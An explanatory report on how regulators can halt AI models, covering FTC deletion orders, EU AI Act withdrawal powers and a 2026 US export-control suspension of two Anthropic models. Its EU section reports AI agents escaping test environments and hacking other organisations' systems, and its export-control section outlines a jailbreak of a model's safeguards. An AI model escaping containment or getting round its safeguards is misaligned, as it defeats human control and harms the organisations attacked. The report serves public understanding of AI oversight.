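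The Cross-Border Data Forum's review *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls DeepSeek "effectively excluded from the Italian market". That is hard to accept, because AGCM's decision involves warnings for Italian users, which would be pointless if DeepSeek had no users in Italy. The review is more convincing about what regulators can achieve through negotiation. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with more safeguards. That August the authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned training, so nobody lost a service they relied on.

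### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and has used it to make companies destroy models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained a face-recognition model on customers' pictures without proper consent. In May 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete the model and the face data used to build it. Perez explains that deleting only the photographs would have let Everalbum keep the model it had collected them to train.

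The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. A court order in February 2024 required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order prevented its return but did not shut down a system in use.

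Both companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. Enforcement is also weak because, although each company had to swear that it had deleted the models, an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy exists. Deletion is permanent, which makes it a poor response to a suspected danger that may turn out not to be real.

The FTC's general powers cover commercial AI developers, which sectoral regulators generally can't reach, but not many of the organizations those regulators oversee. The law exempts banks and airlines, and most nonprofit hospitals also fall outside the FTC's powers. In the example of the missing "not", the FTC could act against the developer if it could show that the faulty model was an unfair practice. This would require proof of a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits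 didn't outweigh. To stop the model before winning its case, the FTC would normally need an injunction from a federal court.

### Sector experts or a central authority

The case for leaving control with sectoral regulators is that the harm an error does depends on where the model is used. Omitting the word "not" from a medical record can kill a patient, while the same mistake in a summary of a novel hardly matters. The FAA can tell an airline to have its staff read maintenance reports themselves again, which prevents most of the harm in aviation with a small fraction of the disruption of withdrawing the model from everyone. The FAA also knows how many mechanics that would take. A new agency responsible for all AI would have to learn such details about every industry, probably during an emergency.

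Firms also complain about answering to two sets of rules. The EU's May 2026 deal to amend the AI Act changed how the Act applies to products already covered by sectoral law. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes the deal as the first political admission that the original version had caused major problems for these products. That is a good argument against duplicate paperwork, but it doesn't show that a medical-device regulator could deal with a fault in a model that thousands of other businesses use.

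Supporters of a central authority can point to the grounding of the 737 MAX. The FAA didn't have to persuade each airline to stop flying the aircraft, or wait for each to find the flaw, because it was responsible for the aircraft wherever it flew in the United States. No sectoral regulator has comparable responsibility for a general-purpose model. Some dangers also fall outside every sector. If a model helps criminals break into computers, its lawful customers may notice nothing wrong, and their regulators have no product to recall.

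Perez wants governments to have emergency authority to halt AI through the infrastructure it runs on, and supervisors and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence. The EU has done part of this by giving the European Commission powers over general-purpose models. A central authority could have ordered the developer to restore the earlier version that still wrote "not". But if no earlier version were safe, the authority would need to ask the hospital, bank and airline regulators what would happen when the summaries stopped.

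## European Union powers to restrict, withdraw or recall AI

The EU AI Act creates two procedures for taking AI off the European market. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for the first, which covers AI systems such as a hospital's triage tool. The European Commission, through its AI Office, is responsible for the second, which covers general-purpose models. If a model began dropping the word "not" from summaries, as in the earlier example, the first procedure would apply to the products that hospitals and banks had bought, and the second to the model inside them.

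### Removing an AI system

The provider (the Act's word for the developer) is supposed to act first. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause.

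The Act also lets authorities step in, because providers may disagree that anything is wrong. Under *Article 79*, as the European Commission publishes it, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law has a shorter limit.

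Fifteen working days is the maximum deadline, so an authority could demand removal by the next morning. EU product law normally gives the company at least ten working days to comment before an order, but in an urgent case the authority can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards.

The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't do so in time, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from its national market, and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified.

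An objection to a national measure starts the Union safeguard procedure. Under *Article 81*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission consults the company and the authority that acted, then decides whether the measure was justified. It must decide within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a banned practice. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

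If a high-risk AI system complies with the rules but is still dangerous, Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority require the company to remove the risk. The European Commission then reviews the national measure. Neither step has a fixed deadline. This power could be useful against new kinds of failure that no rule covers yet.

Article 83 covers formal breaches, such as a missing CE mark (the label declaring that a product meets EU rules) or a failure to register the system in the EU database. The authority first gives the provider time to fix the problem. If the breach continues, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled. A hospital could therefore lose an effective tool because its supplier did not complete the paperwork, although the authority's response must be proportionate.

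These powers cover only some AI systems. Under Recital 157 of the Act, the risk procedure applies to high-risk systems, banned systems, and risky systems that break the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is AI. A drafting assistant that gives bad advice may fit none of these categories. General EU product law also covers products that endanger users' health or safety, but it is unclear how far regulators could use it against a chatbot that broke no specific rule.

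### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the rules that authorities would enforce through these procedures. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 20, and the deployer's duty to suspend use now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Articles 79 to 83 have applied since August 2026, but for now authorities can use them mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

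The high-risk rules will not apply to many older systems even after those dates. If a company sells the first unit of an AI diagnostic device in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Medical-device law would still apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

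The Omnibus also amended *Article 75*. In the European Commission's edition, the AI Office alone enforces the Act when one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or when the AI forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule for companies that make both has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure, and some systems provided by police forces and financial institutions.

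National authorities generally remain responsible for products that one company builds on another's model. For example, if a hospital buys a summariser from a medical software firm, the national authority is responsible for the summariser even if it runs on an OpenAI model. If the hospital's staff paste records into ChatGPT instead, the AI Office is responsible for that product.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act therefore can't use the Act to ban it. It can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office has up to four months to say it will act or explain why it won't. Data protection authorities keep their own emergency powers, so Italy could still restrict ChatGPT much as it did in 2023.

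The AI Office can order changes to the systems it supervises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the Office can open an investigation on reasonable suspicion of a breach, inspect and seal business premises in the EU, and use the corrective measures in EU product law, including immediate withdrawal. The Omnibus allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

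### Asking a provider to withdraw a model

A case against a general-purpose model could begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint from a company that builds on the model.

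Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Commission's powers as escalating steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Systemic risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, are specific to the most capable models and could cause serious harm across the EU.

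The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these cases. It lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and host servers. The Commission can have the same access as the provider's own employees, and can make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If the Commission has people who know how to use this access, it could have much better information about a model than an aviation or banking regulator has.

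The final step is a request for measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request providers to:

- comply with their duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
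- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

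Article 93 sets no specific level of danger for withdrawal, beyond the general test of what is necessary and appropriate. That gives the Commission a lot of discretion but leaves room for argument. The fault in the summaries could hurt people in every member state, yet a provider could say that omitting "not" is an ordinary mistake that has little to do with the special capabilities of the most advanced models. If so, the Commission would find it hard to show a systemic risk, and the provider might have met all its paperwork duties. The powers over models suit dangers such as cyberattacks better than common errors in a model that many people rely on.

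#### Why a "request" is binding

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with its request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the same fine for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion.

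Even so, a fine might not be enough to make a provider withdraw its main product. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU. The maximum fine would be €600 million, or about 44 days of its EU sales. If the provider expected a withdrawal to last a year, paying the fine might be cheaper, leaving aside running costs and the chance of further fines.

A provider that refused the Commission's request to withdraw a model would also face practical consequences. Banks and hospitals would be reluctant to keep using the model, and victims could cite the request in court. But the Act's daily penalties, which apply to AI systems under the AI Office, don't cover refusing a request about a model. This gap is strange because a dangerous model could affect far more people than any one system built on it.

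### The promise in the Code of Practice

Many leading providers have also promised to act without being asked if a model is unacceptably risky. They signed the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take appropriate measures, which include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary.

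According to Christoph, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta is the most prominent company that hasn't signed. The promise is more explicit than anything in the companies' own frameworks.

Each company defines what it considers an acceptable risk, which is a weakness because a company under commercial pressure could set lenient criteria or decide that a worrying test result falls just inside them. However, the AI Office can question those judgements, and a provider that broke its own criteria would struggle to convince the Commission that it was managing systemic risk properly.

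### How long an urgent case would take

The law sets deadlines for only some steps in an urgent case. The first column in the table covers the situation after the rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

| Step | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports a serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; signatories of the Code promise a first report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
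| Authority investigates | **No deadline** for the evaluation | **No deadline** |
| Company withdraws the product after an order or request | 15 working days at most | **No deadline in the Act**; the Commission can set one |
| Authority acts if the company refuses | **No deadline** for a national ban | **No deadline** for a fine, but the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |
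| Measure covers the whole EU | 3 months for objections; 6 months for the Commission's decision if there is one | A request can cover the whole EU from the start |

An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. Those measures could include withdrawing the AI system if nothing less would remove a serious risk.

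Suppose that in 2028 a triage tool starts sending heart-attack patients home, and its provider disputes the evidence. A cautious authority spends ten days evaluating the tool, then gives the provider the full 15 working days, or three weeks, to recall it. The provider refuses, and the authority bans the tool on day 32. If another country objects to the ban, the Commission has until about day 214 to decide. Hospitals elsewhere could keep using the tool for about seven months unless their own authorities act sooner. An authority that treated the case as an emergency could impose its national ban within days.

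#### Interim measures against a model

The Commission can act quickly against AI models under its own procedural rules, not under the AI Act. Article 5(3) of the July 2026 regulation lets it order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can stop a provider from making a model available on the market, and needs only a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

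The Commission could therefore act before it finished an evaluation or knew exactly what was wrong with the model. Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the same procedural rights as companies under EU product law. The Commission would therefore normally have to hear the provider before acting, but in an emergency it could act first and hear the provider later.

The power may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may end in fines. A provider could argue that taking a model off the market goes well beyond such arrangements, and that only the EU's legislators could create this power. The legislators put the Commission's interim powers over large online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself.

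The regulation provides for interim measures only "before opening proceedings" that might lead to a fine, and sets no limit on how long they can last. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base any fine on the underlying breach. The Commission also couldn't use this power against a dangerous model if there were no sign that its provider had broken the Act.

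### What the Commission can't stop

A withdrawal under the Act concerns a model's or system's availability in the EU, so the Commission can't make Anthropic or OpenAI stop serving an American hospital. The Act still applies to providers wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the regulator can act against a company even if its address is in the US.

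The company would decide what happened outside Europe. It might withdraw the model worldwide because the Commission's evidence had convinced it, or because running two versions was too much trouble. It could also block European customers and keep the model available elsewhere, much as OpenAI blocked users in Italy when that country acted against ChatGPT in 2023. A European withdrawal would protect European patients fairly well from a fault in medical summaries. It would be much less effective against a model that helped criminals attack European companies, since the criminals could use it from abroad.

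The Commission also can't directly switch off an AI system. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button for their human overseers, but it doesn't let an authority press it. Perez points out that the requirement leaves open who may stop the system and when. For a hosted model, the Commission has to tell the provider to block its customers' access and then check that it has done so. If the provider refused, authorities might be able to use EU product law to have internet companies restrict access to its website, but that wouldn't cut off every program already connected to the model.

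Downloaded models are harder to recall because the provider can't disable the copies. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but doesn't explain what recalling a model would mean.

### A preference for dialogue

The AI Office would rather persuade companies than give them orders. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these talks with providers since 2025 and expected to continue or intensify them after its formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It may use those powers when dialogue isn't enough.

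There is a good case for starting this way, because the provider knows the most about its model and can fix many problems without taking it away from anyone. If the company in the example agreed to restore the version that still wrote "not", hospitals would lose almost nothing. A formal case could take months to produce the same result.

But dialogue can also waste time in an emergency, because the company has more to gain from delay than the Commission does. Outsiders may never learn what the company promised. The AI Office must publish its decisions to accept binding commitments about the AI systems it supervises, but Article 93 contains no such requirement for models. A hospital might keep relying on a model without knowing officials had been worried about it for weeks.

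Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission's powers therefore cover the newest models first. This makes sense if those models are the most dangerous, though some businesses may still depend on older ones.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first formal cases under these rules may concern AI agents that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Foo reported on 31 July that the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

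*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December 2026, though the decision might slip into January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would not suspend any model, but it would start a process that could end in a fine. The Commission could close the case if it found no grounds for one.

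Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these tests, a dispute that Constantin (2026) covers in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for such work before their release. If the agents were running on an unreleased model, the companies can argue that the Commission had nothing on the European market to regulate.

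The Commission could point out that the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and that the agents reached the real world. The companies could reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and that they had meant to keep the agents inside one. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use.

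The argument for an exemption is much weaker if the model was already on the market. One of the Anthropic incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released in June to a small group of organisations. It would matter whether any of those organisations were in the EU, and whether a version tested without its usual safeguards counts as the same model.

Even if the Commission won this argument, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy. Taking a model away from European customers wouldn't stop its developer from testing it in California, where the agents could escape again. The Commission could instead request stronger containment during tests, which would address the danger directly without taking a tool away from hospitals. But it can require this only if its evaluation finds a serious systemic risk or the company agrees.

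### Too weak or too broad

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU learned "from a corporate blog" that an agent had escaped and compromised another company. The Next Web also quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, who wants companies to prevent such incidents instead of correcting them afterwards. Both criticisms concern what happens before the Commission uses its powers, and its right to withdraw a model is of little use if officials hear about the danger too late.

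The AI Office also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Since August it has been able to demand such access and fine companies that refuse, so another such delay would be harder to excuse. Christoph considers the office badly understaffed and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has since enlarged its enforcement team and opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

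Industry groups worry more about what the Commission might do with its powers. The *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection for models' security and more legal certainty in the draft procedural rules. The security concern is reasonable because the final rules let the Commission obtain a model's weights and have logging turned off. If somebody stole the weights during an evaluation, the provider might have no record of how it happened. Appointed experts must follow security protocols, but every additional person with access adds some risk.

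Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to find out what deployers such as hospitals or banks would lose before it requests a withdrawal. Financial supervisors, by contrast, must consider disruption to banks before making them stop using a critical supplier. The Commission must act proportionately and could ask national authorities for this information, but in an emergency it might have only a few hours to do so.

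The evidence so far suggests that the Commission is more likely to act too late than too readily. Four months after its powers took effect, it was still deciding whether to open its first cases. It may also have to consider trade retaliation. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. If withdrawing an American model could lead to tariffs on European cars, the Commission would tolerate more danger before suspending it.

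## Export controls used as a shutdown order in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government had no law written for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, so it used an export control order instead. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from customers everywhere, including Americans, within five hours of receiving the order.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking.

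Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that every leading developer's models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

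On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early that day. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat in a call at 1 p.m.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

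### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

Export controls restrict the transfer of software and technical knowledge as well as the shipment of sensitive goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India who is on a temporary visa, their company has exported the design to India under the rule.

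BIS usually publishes its controls, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

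A letter takes effect at once, and the company gets no hearing beforehand. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that a letter, unlike a licence decision, doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Lutnick warned Anthropic of civil and criminal penalties, so the company would have risked these penalties by leaving the models on while it disputed the letter.

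Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security;
- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

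The second provision fits the order badly, because the order applied to all foreign persons, including those with no link to an intelligence service. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

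### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5 users send text to a server and get text back. The weights, which a rival would need to run its own copy, never leave Anthropic's computers. It is therefore disputed whether the company exports anything when a customer in Toronto asks a question.

BIS's own past positions are the best argument that it lacks power over remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had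 it.

The government's best argument is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. If a model writes a working attack for a foreign user, the user has certainly received that information. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way.

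Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and didn't specify which controlled items those answers would help anyone build. It also compares distillation to reverse engineering. A programmer can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States.

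The argument from outputs would support an order to keep attack code from foreign users much better than a ban that also stops them from asking Fable for a recipe. The government could defend the wider ban if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate attack code from harmless output, so the legal question depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was. The government's case is strongest for banning foreign employees who handle the weights directly, but Rozenshtein warns that banning them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

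Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post in which David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious.

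Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller issue, in which the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, arguing that every developer's safeguards have similar gaps.

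Later tests supported Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers had obtained. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but her assessment is still more independent than the company's own.

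These comparisons matter because a suspension prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with another model. If attackers could do 95% of the harm with other models, the 2% threshold in the earlier example would rise to 40%.

The government could answer that the demonstration was a warning about what else might get through. Fable had Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, and an administration official told Axios that no other model reached that level. On Friday afternoon nobody could be sure that a better version of the technique wouldn't unlock them. Anthropic's tests can't rule that out completely, because they covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. But the company says that thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before launch produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

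#### What remains undisclosed

The government has not explained what evidence it had when Lutnick signed the letter. Kessler told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it is unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claims.

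The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

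If those were the real worries, fixing the jailbreak wouldn't have resolved them, and Anthropic may have spent the first days addressing the wrong concern.

### How the models returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those.

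Mythos 5 came back for some users on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

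On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls in the original letter, citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public could use Fable again on 1 July.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This conflicts with the government's earlier view that the old safeguards were too weak to leave in place.

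Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that it can test them and their safeguards before a broad release;
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

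The company began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first of these. An agreed scale might have given both sides a more precise basis for their argument on 12 June than the word "serious".

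### Fast action on weak public evidence

About a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown, compared with three days between the second 737 MAX crash and the American grounding. One letter to one company ended access in every country, a reach that no other decision-maker described so far can match.

But that reach was partly an accident. The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone only because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. If developers start verifying nationality, the next such order may leave a model available to a large domestic market. Export controls would also be hard to use against the earlier example of a model that dropped the word "not" from medical records, because that fault has nothing to do with foreigners.

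The episode was also only a partial test of suspending a system that people rely on. Fable had been public for three days, and customers could go back to the Claude models they had used the week before. Cyber defenders using Mythos 5, however, had no equal substitute. The government probably didn't need to cut them off so abruptly, because Anthropic already knew which organisations had Mythos 5. The first letter could have included the arrangement of 26 June, with its list of approved organisations and permission for their foreign staff.

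#### The suspicion of retaliation

The administration had been feuding publicly with Anthropic for months, and the company was already suing over the Pentagon's labeling it a supply-chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been motivated more by a wish to hurt a company they disliked than by fear of the model.

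Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, and before its dispute with Anthropic was over, it also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back a model. Both facts fit a real fear of AI-assisted hacking better than a campaign against one company. Officials may still have given Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they would have given another company.

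Even without a grudge, officials had a reason to act too readily. If hackers had used Fable to attack banks, the public would have blamed the government for ignoring a warning, whereas the shutdown mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers. Amazon had mixed interests, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, but Rasser also describes it as a competitor. Anthropic had a conflict of interest too, because it was defending a new flagship product while preparing to sell shares to the public.

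#### Whether urgency justified the process

One export lawyer defends the order in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The lawyer argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. This is a good reason to issue an emergency order without a prior hearing, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX.

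It doesn't explain why the government gave no reasons afterwards. The FAA published its order, the similarities between the two crashes that prompted it, and the deadline for challenging it in court. Italy's data protection authority published the conditions on which ChatGPT could return. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it had a national security concern but gave no specifics. It published neither the evidence nor a test the company had to pass. Even after the partial release, Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

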